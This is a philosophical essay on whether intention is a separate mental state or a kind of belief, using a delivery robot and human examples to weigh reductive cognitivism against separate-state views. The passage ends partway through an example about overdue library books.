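# Are an agent's options only uncertainty about what it will do? The case for and against a separate state of intention

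## The objection, and what would count as an answer

An intention is the state of having settled on doing something, now or later. Philosophers of action, decision theorists and designers of artificial agents disagree about how it relates to belief. On the reductive view, an agent has options only in the sense that it is unsure what it will do, and an intention is the belief it holds once it is sure. The separate-state view holds that intention is a representational state distinct from belief, with its own role and its own rules of revision.

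Suppose a delivery robot has stopped at a fork in a path. Its model of the world gives rain a probability of 0.3 and its own turning left a probability of 0.5. Both numbers are credences, meaning degrees of belief from 0 to 1. The number for the left turn is also an act credence, which is an agent's credence that it will itself perform a given action. An engineer who looked only at the robot's memory might well conclude that the two numbers don't differ in kind. Both are stored in the same table and obey the same rules, and events will soon move both to 0 or 1.

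Turning left is, however, an option for the robot, an action it could perform if it chose to. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) explains this sense of "could" by contrasting someone who has fallen out of a helicopter with a hiker at a junction. The person falling will reach the ground whatever she believes or wants. Which way the hiker goes depends on her beliefs and desires, and on how these combine into a decision. That decision may still have causes. Schwarz points out that engineers take it for granted that they can predict an artificial agent's actions from its architecture and inputs. So the robot can have two options even if its designers know which way it will go. These are recognised options if the robot's own model represents them.

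### Three steps of the objection

The objection begins with the claim that recognised options need no representation beyond uncertainty. While the robot works out which turn is better, it has to keep both turns open, and explicit uncertainty already does this. Uncertainty is explicit when it takes a form the agent can use, such as a set of possibilities or a probability distribution. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* lists the philosopher Daniel Dennett among those who hold that deliberation presupposes only this kind of openness.

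The next step is that when the robot decides, its credence in turning left rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, and the resulting belief is the intention. The last and strongest step is that an architecture needs no separate store for intentions. It would still have goals, which nobody in this dispute proposes to remove, but it would keep no record of having settled on something beyond its beliefs.

Taken literally, the step about options fails. If the weather and the turn are independent, the robot's credences cover four combinations: left and rain 0.15, left and dry 0.35, right and rain 0.15, right and dry 0.35. Nothing in these figures indicates that the robot chooses the turn rather than the weather. Restricting the claim to uncertainty about the robot's own movements doesn't quite solve the problem, because the robot may be just as unsure whether it will skid on wet leaves, and skidding isn't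 one of its options.

In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) imagines a hiker at a fork who says that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, and that he can't yet tell which he will take. Kapitan concludes that an agent takes an action to be open if he presumes both that he would perform it if and only if he chose to, and that his beliefs leave it unsettled whether he will. Rain and skidding fail the first condition because the agent doesn't presume that they depend on his choice. A reductionist can accept this condition, since a presumption about what would follow from a choice is itself a belief. But that belief contains the notion of choosing, which Kapitan treats as a kind of intending, so the reductionist must explain that too. The reductionist's case therefore depends mostly on the step about intention.

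It is less clear whether options require uncertainty at all. Kapitan describes Nadia, a customer in an ice cream shop who believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. She also believes that her dislike of the taste and her fear of a rash will cause her not to choose it. Kapitan concludes that she no longer regards it as open. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) disagrees about cases like this. She argues that a person can be certain what she will do and still have the decision to make, so long as she takes the outcome to depend on that decision. If Hieronymi is right, the robot could assign a credence of 1 to turning left and still have two options.

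Someone can also accept one of the steps without the others, as Fernandes (2016) shows in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*. She groups Kapitan with the philosopher Isaac Levi because both explain an agent's options partly by her ignorance of what she will choose, but neither reduces her decision to a belief. David Velleman identifies decisions with beliefs that bring about their own truth, but denies that an agent must be ignorant of her choice to feel free. When designing an agent, an engineer could accept that intentions are beliefs and still store them in a separate file for speed.

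### What the separate-state view asserts

A defender of a separate state of intention claims that when a robot settles on turning left, it enters a state that guides its motors and its further planning, and that the rules for keeping or dropping this state differ from the rules for belief. She can grant that a robot which intends to turn left normally also believes that it will. She need not hold that the two states are in different hardware or that the robot's choice is uncaused.

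The claim that intention involves a belief is often confused with the claim that intention is a belief. There is decent evidence for the first. The philosopher Paul Grice noticed how odd it is to say "I intend to do A, but I might not do it", and people usually announce an intention with "I am going to", which looks like a statement of belief. Both observations appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). They are compatible with intention being a separate state, just as remembering a party involves believing that it took place but is more than that belief.

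Cognitivism about intention, the thesis that intending is or involves believing that one will act, covers both claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone holds the stronger claim in its bare form, that intending to do something is no more than believing some proposition. Cognitivists add conditions. For Velleman, the belief must be a self-fulfilling expectation that arises from a desire for its fulfilment and represents itself as such. Gilbert Harman requires that it be able to guide and motivate action through practical thought. Ratoff examines a radical cognitivism that also reduces the requirements of practical reasoning to those of theoretical rationality, and counts economy among its attractions.

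The real disagreement is about the added conditions. If a belief becomes an intention by controlling the motors, something in the robot must determine which beliefs control them. Otherwise the forecast "I will skid" would make the robot skid. A reductionist will call this a property of certain beliefs, and her opponent will call it the separate state. Their disagreement is partly verbal, but they also disagree about whether the states that control the motors follow different rules than ordinary beliefs.

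Intentions for the future raise the question of storage more sharply, because the agent holds them before it is time to act. Kapitan describes a Mr Hawkins who decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three. By 2:44 he is no longer thinking about this and is considering a game of golf. A minute later his secretary reminds him, and he readily accepts the reminder. On Kapitan's reading, he may have had the intention all along without consulting it, just as people have beliefs they aren't thinking about.

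An agent can do the right thing at three o'clock without having stored an intention. It may instead have a policy, a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. In AIXI, the theoretical model of an agent described in *Embedded Agency* (2019), each action is a function of all the earlier actions, observations and rewards. A robot with a rule like that could return to its charger at six every evening without deciding at noon to do so.

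### Where the two probabilities enter a decision

The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the option. There are two main ways to understand "given". Schwarz sets out both. In evidential decision theory the weight is the agent's credence in the outcome O conditional on the option X:

EU(X) = Σ U(O) · Cr(O | X)

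Causal decision theory replaces it with the credence in O on the supposition that the agent were to choose X:

EU(X) = Σ U(O) · Cr(O \ X)

The sum runs over the outcomes, and U(O) is the utility of an outcome, a measure of how much the agent values it.

Suppose the left path is short and exposed, worth 10 to the robot in dry weather and 2 in rain, while the right path has a roof and is worth 8 either way. If the turn and the weather are independent, both formulas give the left path 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so the robot should go right. If its credence in rain were 0.2, the left path would score 8.4 and the robot should go left. Its act credence makes no difference. A conditional credence is a ratio, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. Here it is the credence in rain and a left turn together, divided by the credence in a left turn. With an act credence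 of 0.5 that is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3, and with 0.9 it is 0.27 / 0.9 = 0.3. The ratio is undefined only when the act credence is 0.

Each option the robot evaluates must leave the weather open. "Turn left and stay dry" would score 10 and outscore every other option, but the robot cannot choose it. Schwarz makes the same point with a walker who is unsure whether the berries on a bush are blueberries or poisonous. If "eat a blueberry" counted as one of her options, her calculation would leave out the risk of poison.

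The tidy separation between the two credences breaks down when the action carries information. Suppose a humidity sensor nudges the steering towards the roofed path whenever rain is near. Turning left is now a sign of dry weather, and the robot's credence in rain is 0.1 given a left turn and 0.5 given a right turn. Evidential expected utility gives the left path 9.2 and recommends it. Causal expected utility keeps the weight at 0.3, since steering does not change the weather, and still recommends the right. (The difference is one between conditioning on the turn, as evidence of its causes, and intervening on it, as something set from outside.)

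In this version, even the causal sum depends on the act credence. The robot's overall credence in rain is an average of 0.1 and 0.5, weighted by how likely it thinks it is to take each turn. Once its credence in turning left passes 0.625, its credence in rain is below 0.25 and the left path becomes the better option. The act credence affects the result as evidence about the weather, much as a barometer reading would. A reductionist may welcome that practical influence, but nothing in the calculation settles the robot on a turn.

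### Direction of fit

Philosophers often separate belief from intention by direction of fit, an idea that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe, John Searle and Lloyd Humberstone. An agent who discovers that a belief is false should change the belief to match the world, while an agent with an unfulfilled intention should act to make the world match the intention. Kissine (2007) reports that Searle describes this difference in terms of responsibility. The subject is at fault when a belief doesn't fit the world, and the world is at fault when a desire or an intention isn't fulfilled. For Anscombe, someone who fails to do what she intends, and has no false belief about the means, has made a mistake of performance and not of judgement.

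Suppose the robot at the fork has settled on the left path, and its sensors then show it drifting right. If it has only a forecast, it should lower the probability it gives to going left, but if it has an intention, it should steer back to the left. This difference in direction of fit does not distinguish intentions from desires, which also call for changes in the world. The robot might want to inspect both paths, but it can't settle on taking both at once.

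The difference between a belief and a goal lies in how an agent uses a representation, and the representation itself may look the same in either case. The essay *Direction of Fit* describes a robot that shakes hands. Its builders gave it a prior, an initial expectation of how a handshake goes, and a single parameter for how far to update that prior during the shake. At a low setting, the robot hardly revises the expectation, which works like a goal, and its grip is firm and forceful. At a high setting, it revises the expectation completely, as it would a belief, and its grip goes limp.

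This partly helps the reductionist, who can now propose a single store with an adjustable parameter. But the delivery robot needs a high setting for rain, or it will ignore the drops on its sensors, and a low setting for the left turn, or it will give up the turn whenever it drifts. Once the setting varies from item to item, the architecture has a distinction that provides much of what the separate-state view requires.

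### One calculus, two states

Act credences obey the same mathematics as ordinary credences, but this is only weak evidence that they are the same sort of thing. The shares of battery power that go to the robot's motors also lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and they are not beliefs about anything.

A closer case is a robot whose policy is to turn left with probability 0.5, using a random number generator. If it knows its policy, its act credence for turning left is also 0.5. Suppose an engineer resets the generator to 0.8 without updating the robot's model of itself. The robot will turn left more often, but its act credence will stay at 0.5. A fault in the self-model could change the act credence without changing how often the robot turns left. The policy probability and the act credence were therefore separate even when they had the same value and followed the same axioms, because different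 things change them and they have different effects.

Schwarz builds such a separation into decision theory itself. In his example, a robot gives a probability of 0.2 to a slippery floor or a glass wall, so it cannot strictly choose to move left. It can choose a motor command. Schwarz represents each command by a special element in the robot's probability function, and the robot learns, for example, that it moves left with probability 0.8 conditional on that element. When it chooses, it becomes certain of the element. Formally, this looks exactly like a belief reaching probability 1. But the element does not describe a way the world might be, and Schwarz allows that one may want to reserve the word "credence" for the part of the function that does. His command states are a minimal kind of intention, enough to start a movement, but a defender of stored intentions for the future needs more.

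Two variables in a program represent the same state, even if they have different names, when everything that changes one also changes the other to match and both have the same effects.

### Four questions

What settles the matter in a given agent is therefore how the state behaves. Four questions bring this out.

1. Does evidence revise the state, or do reasons for acting? Hieronymi compares predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. Both leave you expecting to lose, but your opponent's strength supports the prediction, while the decision rests on whatever you think losing has going for it. At the fork, a log of nine left turns in the last ten mornings bears on whether the robot will turn left. The roof over the right path bears on whether to. Donald Davidson thought this difference the strongest argument against identifying intention with belief. The two kinds of reason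 can overlap, since a robot that knows it follows good reasons can treat them as evidence of what it will do. The informative cases are those where the log and the reasons disagree.

2. On a mismatch, does the agent change the state or the world? This is direction of fit as a test. The answer may be a matter of degree, as in the handshake robot, and it may differ between items in one memory.

3. Can belief and intention vary independently? A robot that has settled on an icy left path may put its chance of getting up it at only 0.6. Another may be nearly certain of going left because a remote operator is about to steer it there, without having settled on anything. A reductionist can reply that intention raises an agent's confidence above what it would otherwise have been, without raising it all the way to 1. That saves a link between the two states, at the price of making the intention harder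 to read off from the credence alone.

4. What behaviour is lost if a designer removes the separate state? At an ordinary fork, perhaps none: a robot that recalculates expected utility at every moment will usually take the same path as one that stores its choice. But in the version where turn and weather are independent, the left path is better exactly when the credence in rain is below 0.25. If the estimate hovers around that figure, the recalculating robot may swing back and forth, while a stored intention that resists reconsideration would carry it down one path. Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as elements of plans, expects losses of this kind in projects that extend over time or involve other agents. The reductionist can try to recover the steadiness by adding a cost for turning back, so a fair test has to use the best design she can build from beliefs and goals.

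## A person who decides by predicting what she will do

Ruth, a historian, has an invitation to speak at a conference next February. The place is pleasant, the topic interests her, she is free and the trip won't inconvenience her family. She thinks it over and tells the organiser that she'll be there. Schwenkler uses a case like this in *Intention as Belief* to show how closely intention and belief go together. The reasoning that led Ruth to intend to go seems also to have led her to believe that she will go.

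On the most thorough version of the reductive view, Ruth's deciding to go was nothing more than her coming to expect that she would. Most people would say instead that she expects to go because she decided to. In *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, Ratoff (2023) argues that someone who deliberates is trying to predict what she will do from the evidence she has. On his view, her intentions are some of these predictions, and her reasons for acting are some of the evidence for them. He accepts that intentions and desires exist, but claims that both are kinds of belief, governed only by the rules of evidence.

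### From outcomes to muscles

Ruth first considers outcomes she could bring about, such as a few lively days among colleagues or a quiet week at home. She has a lifetime of evidence about which outcomes she pursues for their own sake, and she has watched other people too. From this evidence she infers that she will pursue the lively days. Ratoff calls this belief a telic intention, an intention to bring something about for no further purpose. His examples of such ends are well-being and autonomy, one's own and other people's.

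Ruth then works out the means by reasoning backwards. She treats the lively days as if she had already observed them and looks for their most likely cause, then for the most likely cause of that, and so on. She infers that she spoke at the conference, that she had accepted the invitation, and that before that she had typed a reply. Each belief she infers this way is an intention to take a means. The inference continues unconsciously until it yields a prediction that certain muscles in her fingers are about to contract. The prediction makes them contract, and Ruth types her acceptance.

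Predicting a muscle contraction does not always produce one. Ratoff imagines a scientist who makes someone's arm twitch by stimulating the muscles. The victim can predict the next twitch, but his prediction doesn't cause it. Ratoff therefore proposes that a prediction moves the muscles only if it is a prediction that they will contract *because of this very prediction*. The victim attributes his twitches to the scientist, so he never makes such a prediction. Velleman calls beliefs with this content reflective.

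This isn't enough for intentions above the level of single muscles. Michael Bratman describes a pessimistic actor who believes that this very belief will make him stumble over his lines. The actor's belief is reflective, but he doesn't intend to stumble. Ratoff points out that the actor needs no plan for stumbling, since he thinks the belief alone will make him stumble. Ratoff therefore adds a clause about how the belief works. Ruth intends to speak if she believes that this very belief will lead her to speak intentionally, by putting rational pressure on her to do so. To keep the word "intentionally" from making this circular, he explains acting intentionally as acting from a plan and in the way planned, and planning as the backward inference from effects to causes.

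Ruth believes that she will speak, and that she will speak only if she starts making arrangements now. If she then does nothing, her beliefs become inconsistent. She can stop believing that she will speak, stop believing that the arrangements are urgent, or start making them. When she has good evidence for both beliefs, starting the arrangements requires the least change to the rest of her beliefs. An ordinary demand for consistency among beliefs therefore leads her to start.

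This partly answers the question, raised by the robot at the fork, of why some beliefs about its own movements should control its motors and others should not. For Ratoff, the difference is what the beliefs are about. Their content may explain why Ruth ought to start planning, but it doesn't explain why a prediction about her fingers moves her fingers. He simply credits reflective predictions about muscles with that power. He does mention a theory of the brain as a predicting machine, but as a reason to take his view seriously, since the theory seems to entail it. An engineer building Ruth would have to connect beliefs with this content, and no others, to her muscles.

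### How much the milder versions reduce

Most cognitivists don't go this far. The modern debate goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which begins with the observation that "I am going to do such-and-such" often expresses an intention, though the same words can also give an estimate of the future. In 1971 Paul Grice argued that a person who intends to do something must believe that she will do it, but he didn't reduce the intention to the belief. On his account Ruth is also in a separate, wholly practical state, which he called willing, and she infers from it that she will speak.

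In 1976, Gilbert Harman also held that intention involves belief, and he used this to unify reasoning about facts with reasoning about action. Levy explains in *Why Cognitivism?* (2018) that Harman thought reasoning about facts aims to make one's beliefs cohere, and that the same principle covers reasoning about action because intentions involve beliefs. Ruth can't sensibly intend to be in Lisbon and in Oslo on the same morning, because she would then have to believe that she will be in both.

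Kieran Setiya extended the strategy to the rule that people should take the means their ends require, which he explained by a rule that beliefs be consistent. Suppose Ruth intends to speak, and believes she will speak only if her present intention to register leads her to do so. If intending to speak involves believing that she will, then to be consistent she must also believe that her present intention will lead her to register.

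David Velleman's theory of self-fulfilling expectations is the closest to Ratoff's. But Velleman keeps the ordinary notion of desire, and he lets desires supply reasons for action that aren't evidence of anything. Ruth's wish to see her colleagues can count in favour of going even if it gives her no evidence about whether she will.

Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* (2018) that to intend to speak just is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will. But they don't reduce practical reasoning to the kind behind ordinary predictions. Ruth's belief rests on considerations that make speaking seem worthwhile, whereas an ordinary prediction rests on signs that something is likely. They also accept that the rule about taking necessary means doesn't follow from the rules for belief. Their theory therefore makes a stronger claim than Grice's about what an intention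 is, and a much weaker claim than Ratoff's about how people form intentions.

### Economy, speech and planning

Ratoff's main argument is simplicity. If one kind of state, under one set of rules, can explain everything Ruth does, we don't need a second kind in psychology. If evidence can also play the role of reasons for action, the theory of what people ought to do becomes simpler too. The gain in simplicity depends on what the reduction has to add. It gives Ruth's intentions an elaborate content that refers to itself, and it gives some of her predictions a power to move her muscles that others lack.

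A different sort of argument comes from speech. When Ruth says "I'll be there", she announces her intention, but she also seems to make an assertion, which would express a belief. Marušić and Schwenkler think the simplest explanation is that her intention and her belief are the same state.

Levy doubts that such sentences are always assertions. A five-year-old who says she is going to be prime minister is expressing a wish, and a student who hasn't revised may say "I'm going to pass" to reassure himself. Perhaps Ruth is expressing her intention directly, as a wince expresses pain, without reporting a fact about February.

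Even if she does make an assertion, her words may only suggest that she has the belief. Such a suggestion is called a conversational implicature, and a speaker can normally cancel it. Levy tests the idea with a puzzle from G. E. Moore. "It's raining, but I don't believe it is" is absurd to say and would be equally absurd to think. "I'm going to speak, but I don't believe I will" is odd to say, but deciding to speak without believing that one will is less clearly absurd. Whether it is absurd depends largely on how we understand people who intend things they doubt they can manage. If that state of mind is possible, the sentence is odd only as something to say in conversation, and we can learn little about the mind from its oddity.

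Clark (2020), in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, accepts that anyone who intends to do something believes she will do it, but denies that the intention is that belief. He compares this to a planet, which must orbit a star, though the star is neither the planet nor a part of it. Ruth can't intend to speak without believing that she will, but her intention is a different state, one of being headed towards speaking. This is probably the most damaging reply to the argument from speech, because Clark grants every observation about what people say.

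The argument from planning is a little stronger. Once Ruth has decided to go, she books a hotel room and turns down other engagements for that week. This makes sense if she believes that she will be there, whereas even an intense desire to go wouldn't oblige her to do any of it. Levy replies that other people can plan around Ruth's visit because she has told them about it, whatever she believes. Ruth herself can make tentative plans as long as she thinks there is a reasonable chance that she will go. That explains why she would book a room she can cancel, but people often make much firmer plans.

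Planning *around* an event also differs from planning *how* to bring it about. Suppose Ruth expected someone to take her to the conference by force. She would still have reason to pack a coat and cancel her other engagements, but no reason to look up trains. Belief explains the first sort of planning well, but intention differs from expectation in the second. Ratoff needs his extra clause about rational pressure to explain the second sort, while Marušić and Schwenkler need practical reasoning.

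Marušić and Schwenkler also argue against Bratman, who holds that intentions are distinct from beliefs but that a rational person's intentions and beliefs must fit into one consistent model of her future. They point out that nobody makes this demand of imagination. Ruth can imagine rain while believing that the sun is out. They infer that intentions, unlike imaginings, have truth as their standard of correctness, and that a state with this standard is a belief. This inference seems too quick. A recipe has to be consistent with what is in the kitchen if anyone is to cook from it, but recipes aren't true or false. Bratman instead derives the demand from what it takes for a planner to govern her own life.

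Clark also argues against the identity by appealing to truth and falsity. If Ruth intends to speak but stays at home, she hasn't carried out her intention. Her belief that she would speak was false, but it would be strange to call her intention false. Schwenkler answers that people do say in such cases that Ruth was mistaken, or that what she told the organiser was false. They do, but this shows only that she had a false belief, which Clark accepts, and not that the belief was her intention.

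Clark's other argument uses Sarah Paul's description of Anna Karenina. Anna reflects on her reputation and her children and decides to end her affair. Anyone who knew her passion for her lover and her loathing of her husband could see that she will never even try. Clark concludes that Anna believes she will end it but doesn't intend to, because the decision hasn't taken root in her. Schwenkler replies that her belief is exactly as weak as her intention. She would still buy expensive tickets for a getaway if she had the chance, which someone firmly convinced that the affair was over would not do.

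On this defence, strong belief partly consists in being ready to act and holding firm when tempted. Many philosophers understand belief this way. But the delivery robot could have a credence of 0.95 in turning left without any such readiness, so a reductionist who defends Anna's case this way can no longer say that the number in the robot's table is its intention.

### What licenses the belief

While Ruth is deliberating, her evidence leaves it open whether she will speak. Marušić and Schwenkler think this is unavoidable when something is up to the agent, because what she will do depends on the conclusion she is about to reach. Yet Ruth ends up believing outright that she will be there, without having learned anything new about February. If a friend believed it would be sunny because sunshine would be nice, Ruth would accuse him of wishful thinking. Rae Langton similarly objects that on Velleman's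 theory people form intentions by a leap of faith.

This objection doesn't apply to Grice's theory, since Ruth's willing is her evidence. But Clark shows that someone can make this inference without having an intention. An employee longs to tell off his boss. He needs the job and has no intention of doing it, but he knows that his self-control won't last, so he infers from the longing that he eventually will. He has the desire and a belief inferred from it, but he only expects the outburst.

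According to Velleman, as Levy reports him, Ruth may believe that she will do something before she has support for the belief, because forming it provides the support. Once she has the belief, she is aware of it and knows that she is inclined to do what she intends. Suppose that when Ruth believes she will attend a conference, she attends 95 times out of 100, and that when she believes she won't, she attends only twice. If she now believes that she will attend one, her belief has a 95 per cent chance of being true, and so far there is nothing irrational about it.

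But if Ruth had concluded that she wouldn't speak, her prediction would have been even more reliable, correct 98 times out of 100. Evidence supports whichever belief she adopts, but only after she adopts it, so it can't guide her to one belief over the other. It would also be silly for her to stay at home because that is the safer prediction. Velleman can say that her desires determine the choice, because he hasn't reduced desires to beliefs. Someone who wants to explain the choice by beliefs and evidence alone can't give that answer.

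A belief also doesn't become an intention by making itself true. Clark mentions a patient who believes she will recover because she expects that belief to have a placebo effect. She may be right, but she hasn't decided to recover. Marušić and Schwenkler likewise say their view doesn't extend to beliefs that come true merely because someone holds them.

Setiya wants Ruth's belief to have some support before she forms it, and he finds this support in her knowledge of how to do what she intends. But Ruth knows how to stay at home as well as how to give a talk, so her know-how doesn't favour either conclusion. Levy adds that neither Setiya's account nor Velleman's rules out the possibility that Ruth will forget, dither or change her mind before February. Levy therefore thinks that if people do have special knowledge of their own actions, it covers what they are doing now, not what they will do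 months later.

Ratoff gives the most straightforward answer, which is that Ruth does have evidence before she decides, namely how she and other people have behaved in the past. Other people's behavior has to count, because otherwise a child who had never acted could not form a first intention. On Ratoff's view, though, evidence is a reason for Ruth only if it indicates that she will do something as an end or as a means to one, and that she will do it because she is aware of that evidence. A guest who knows from experience that he will offend his host does not thereby have a reason to offend him. Similarly, the number of invitations Ruth has accepted would not by itself be a reason to accept this one.

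Ratoff tests the theory on a prophecy. A seer whom a man believes is reliable tells him that he will intentionally murder his father, and that his belief in this prophecy will lead him to do it in just the way intentions lead to actions. If intentions are beliefs with a certain content, the man seems to acquire an intention to murder just by believing the seer. Ratoff replies that the man has a lifetime of evidence that he does things only as ends in themselves or as means to his ends. Nobody kills a parent as an end in itself, so the man can't rationally believe that he will. He also didn't infer the killing from another of his ends, so his belief isn't an intention to take a means either.

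The reply works because the prophecy is so outlandish. Suppose the seer instead tells Ruth that she will look after her brother's welfare for its own sake and that, as before, she will do so as a result of believing the prophecy. Ratoff thinks people really do have caring for others as an end, so Ruth has no evidence that rules the prophecy out. If she accepts it, she seems to meet his conditions for intending to help her brother just by taking the seer's word.

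Ties and near ties cause a different difficulty. Suppose Ruth could reach the conference equally well by train or by air, and her evidence makes the two equally likely. Someone who has equally good evidence for two incompatible conclusions should suspend judgement, so Ruth would never set off. Ratoff suggests that exact ties never occur, because some asymmetry always makes one option more likely. But if the evidence favours the train by 51 per cent to 49, it warrants only a credence of 0.51, not the belief that she will take the train. Yet a small advantage is often a good enough reason to choose an option. Ratoff could reply that a small advantage is also strong evidence of what Ruth will do, but only if she has reliably taken the slightly better option in the past.

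The hardest case for the appeal to past conduct is a person who wants to change. Suppose that for ten years Ruth has chosen her career whenever it conflicted with her rest. She now thinks this was a mistake and is inclined to turn the invitation down. Her record, including the ends she has pursued, suggests that she will accept, so on Ratoff's theory it seems she can't rationally intend to refuse. He might answer that her new thoughts are evidence too, since people who think such things sometimes do change. That may be true, but she would then be asking whether her thoughts make a refusal likely, when she wanted to know whether they justify one. Marušić and Schwenkler apply Jean-Paul Sartre's term "bad faith" to people who try to settle such matters by prediction.

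They answer that practical reasons can support a belief directly. They take from Velleman a distinction between accepting something in order to reflect the truth and accepting it in order to create the truth. Ruth needs evidence to know whether the conference will take place. But whether she will speak at it is for her to settle, so the relevant considerations are those that make speaking worth doing. Clark calls the first kind of answer receptive and the second directive. Paul objects that without an inference from evidence the belief would have hardly any support. Clark replies that a directive answer gets whatever support it has from the advantages of the action.

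Marušić and Schwenkler deny that this is wishful thinking. They reject the idea that people may believe things because it would be pleasant or useful to believe them. Ruth's reasons concern the value of speaking, and they justify a belief only about something that is up to her, whereas the friend who believes in sunshine can't control the weather. This reply is fair when Ruth can be confident of carrying out her decisions, but it is less convincing when she has good evidence that she might not.

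Marušić and Schwenkler discuss that harder case in *Agency and Evidence*. A runner enters a lottery for places in a marathon and has an 80 per cent chance of getting one. If she gets a place and nothing outside her control interferes, the chance that she will run is also 80 per cent. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but Marušić and Schwenkler argue that the runner has to treat the two figures differently. She can decide to run if she gets a place, but it makes no sense to decide to run on the condition that she runs. She should treat the second figure as a measure of how hard the project is, and she can respond by joining a training group or by watching films about running in the last week to keep up her resolve. If she uses it as a forecast, she will conclude both that she is going to run and that there is a 20 per cent chance that she isn't, which they consider incoherent.

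They grant that this 20 per cent may prevent her from *knowing* that she will run. Similarly, someone who has done a long calculation correctly doesn't know the result if she has good evidence that she often makes mistakes. But they deny that the runner's belief needs adequate evidence.

This answer creates a problem for anyone who hopes to store only beliefs. Suppose the runner has her place and is thinking of buying her parents a non-refundable ticket to come and watch. It costs 90, and is worth 100 to her if she runs and nothing if she doesn't. If she relies on her settled belief that she will run, she expects to gain 10 by buying the ticket. If she uses the forecast of 0.8, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 90 = −10, and she shouldn't buy it. She needs the forecast to decide sensibly about the ticket and the settled belief to keep training, so one number can't serve for both.

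Clark accepts that a person can hold two answers to the same question, a directive "yes" and a receptive "I don't know". Marušić and Schwenkler concede that their theory might seem to differ from Bratman's only in wording, but they say this is because Bratman is a cognitivist at heart. Their theory and Clark's both use the word "belief" for two states that rest on different grounds and respond differently to contrary evidence. An engineer who built either theory into a robot would have to keep those states separate.

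## Doubtful success and foreseen side effects

Donald Davidson imagined a man who wants ten carbon copies of a page. He presses hard on the top sheet but doubts the pressure will reach the bottom one. If all ten copies turn out legible, he has made them intentionally. Davidson used the case to argue that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. Alonso's *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism* extends the case to plans. The man could intend now to make ten copies this afternoon without believing that he will succeed. If so, intending to do something doesn't require believing that one will do it, so the intention can hardly be that belief.

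The copier is sure that he will press but unsure whether pressing will work. Michael Bratman's absent-minded cyclist is unsure whether he will act at all. He intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, which would be easy, but he knows that he tends to go on autopilot once he is on his bicycle, so he believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't.

### Only trying

Gilbert Harman replies that such people intend less than they seem to. The copier intends only to *try* to make ten copies, and he believes that he will try. Brunero's *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality* tests this reply on a man who wants to lift a heavy log that has fallen onto his porch. The man thinks he will succeed only if he bends his knees, yet he doesn't intend to bend them. His planning is plainly flawed. Harman's reply preserves the link between intention and belief, but it makes the flaw hard to identify.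 If the man intends only to try, he can do that without bending his knees, as he did last time, when he failed.

David Velleman suggests instead that "intend" is ambiguous. Sometimes it describes a plan, whose outcome the agent regards as settled, and sometimes a goal the agent is pursuing but doesn't regard as settled. On his view, only plans involve belief. Brunero answers that the man on the porch makes the same mistake even if lifting the log is merely his goal. A cognitivist would need another way to explain the mistake when it concerns a goal, and that explanation would probably cover plans as well.

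The cyclist raises a further difficulty for Harman's reply. He is afraid that he will forget the bookshop, and someone who has forgotten an errand doesn't seem to be trying to run it. So he should doubt that he will try as much as he doubts that he will succeed. Brunero thinks that a forgetful person can still have tried, as when someone tries to remember an anniversary and can't. But that person is at least making an effort, while the cyclist may be thinking about something else all the way home. Harman's reply works better for people who doubt their strength or their equipment than for people who doubt that they will get round to acting.

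### How much confidence an intention needs

David Pears and Kieran Setiya concede more. As Alonso reports, they accept that the copier does not outright believe he will succeed, and hold that intention involves only a partial belief, or credence, which may be well below 1. Pears allows any credence above 0, since people can intend to do things they consider extremely difficult, such as climbing Everest. Setiya requires only that the person be more confident of acting than he would otherwise be. Suppose the copier gives himself a 0.4 chance of making ten legible copies if he presses hard and almost none if he writes normally. Once he has decided to make them, he meets both conditions.

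Robert Audi requires a stronger belief: a person who intends to do something must believe that success is more likely than not. Brunero applies this to three basketball players who were notoriously bad at free throws. Shaquille O'Neal made 53 per cent of his, Wilt Chamberlain 51 and Ben Wallace 42. If all three knew their records, Audi's view implies that O'Neal and Chamberlain intended to score, while Wallace only hoped to. Yet all three presumably aimed in much the same way, so it seems odd to credit only two of them with an intention.

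Even Pears's condition may be too strict. Elizabeth Anscombe described a man hanging from a ledge who intends to hold on, though he is as certain as he can be that he will fall. Brunero replies that the man intends to hold on for as long as he can, which the man doesn't think is impossible. This reply is less natural for Anscombe's example of St Peter, who intends not to deny Christ even once, although Christ has told him that he will. Brunero still thinks intention requires some minimum confidence in success, because a person who was certain of failing would have no use for further planning.

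The lower the minimum credence, the less the belief explains. Ruth's belief that she would be at the conference helped explain why she booked a hotel room, but a credence of 0.1 wouldn't. Brunero points out that people often plan with probabilities instead. For example, a player who sees a teammate about to shoot will move into position for the rebound, even while knowing that she intends to score. Brunero is right about rebounds, but in an example of Alonso's, a man postpones his Sunday run to have dinner with a friend who intends to visit New York that weekend. The man is counting on the visit. Alonso thinks that planners in such cases rely on success, and that a person can rely on something without believing it.

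Partial beliefs also follow looser rules than intentions. In an example of Brunero's, Farmer Joe grows apples, oranges, plums, pears and peaches, and every day he picks four of the five at random to take to market. A shopper who wants all five can consistently give a credence of 0.8 to buying each one. These credences add up to 4, the number of fruits he will find. But if he *intends* to buy each of the five while knowing that Joe will bring only four, he is irrational. A reductionist could say that he should instead have a conditional intention for each fruit, to buy it if it is there. That is good advice, but the rules for credences don't explain why the unconditional intentions are irrational.

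### Two plans for the same books

Richard Holton's best-known example concerns a borrower whose library books are badly overdue. The library will suspend his borrowing rights unless he returns or renews the books today. He could drop them off on his way home from a seminar, but he will probably be so full of ideas that he cycles straight past. He could also renew them online at home, where the password is on a scrap of paper somewhere on his desk, but then he would have to take his laptop home. He packs both the books and the laptop.

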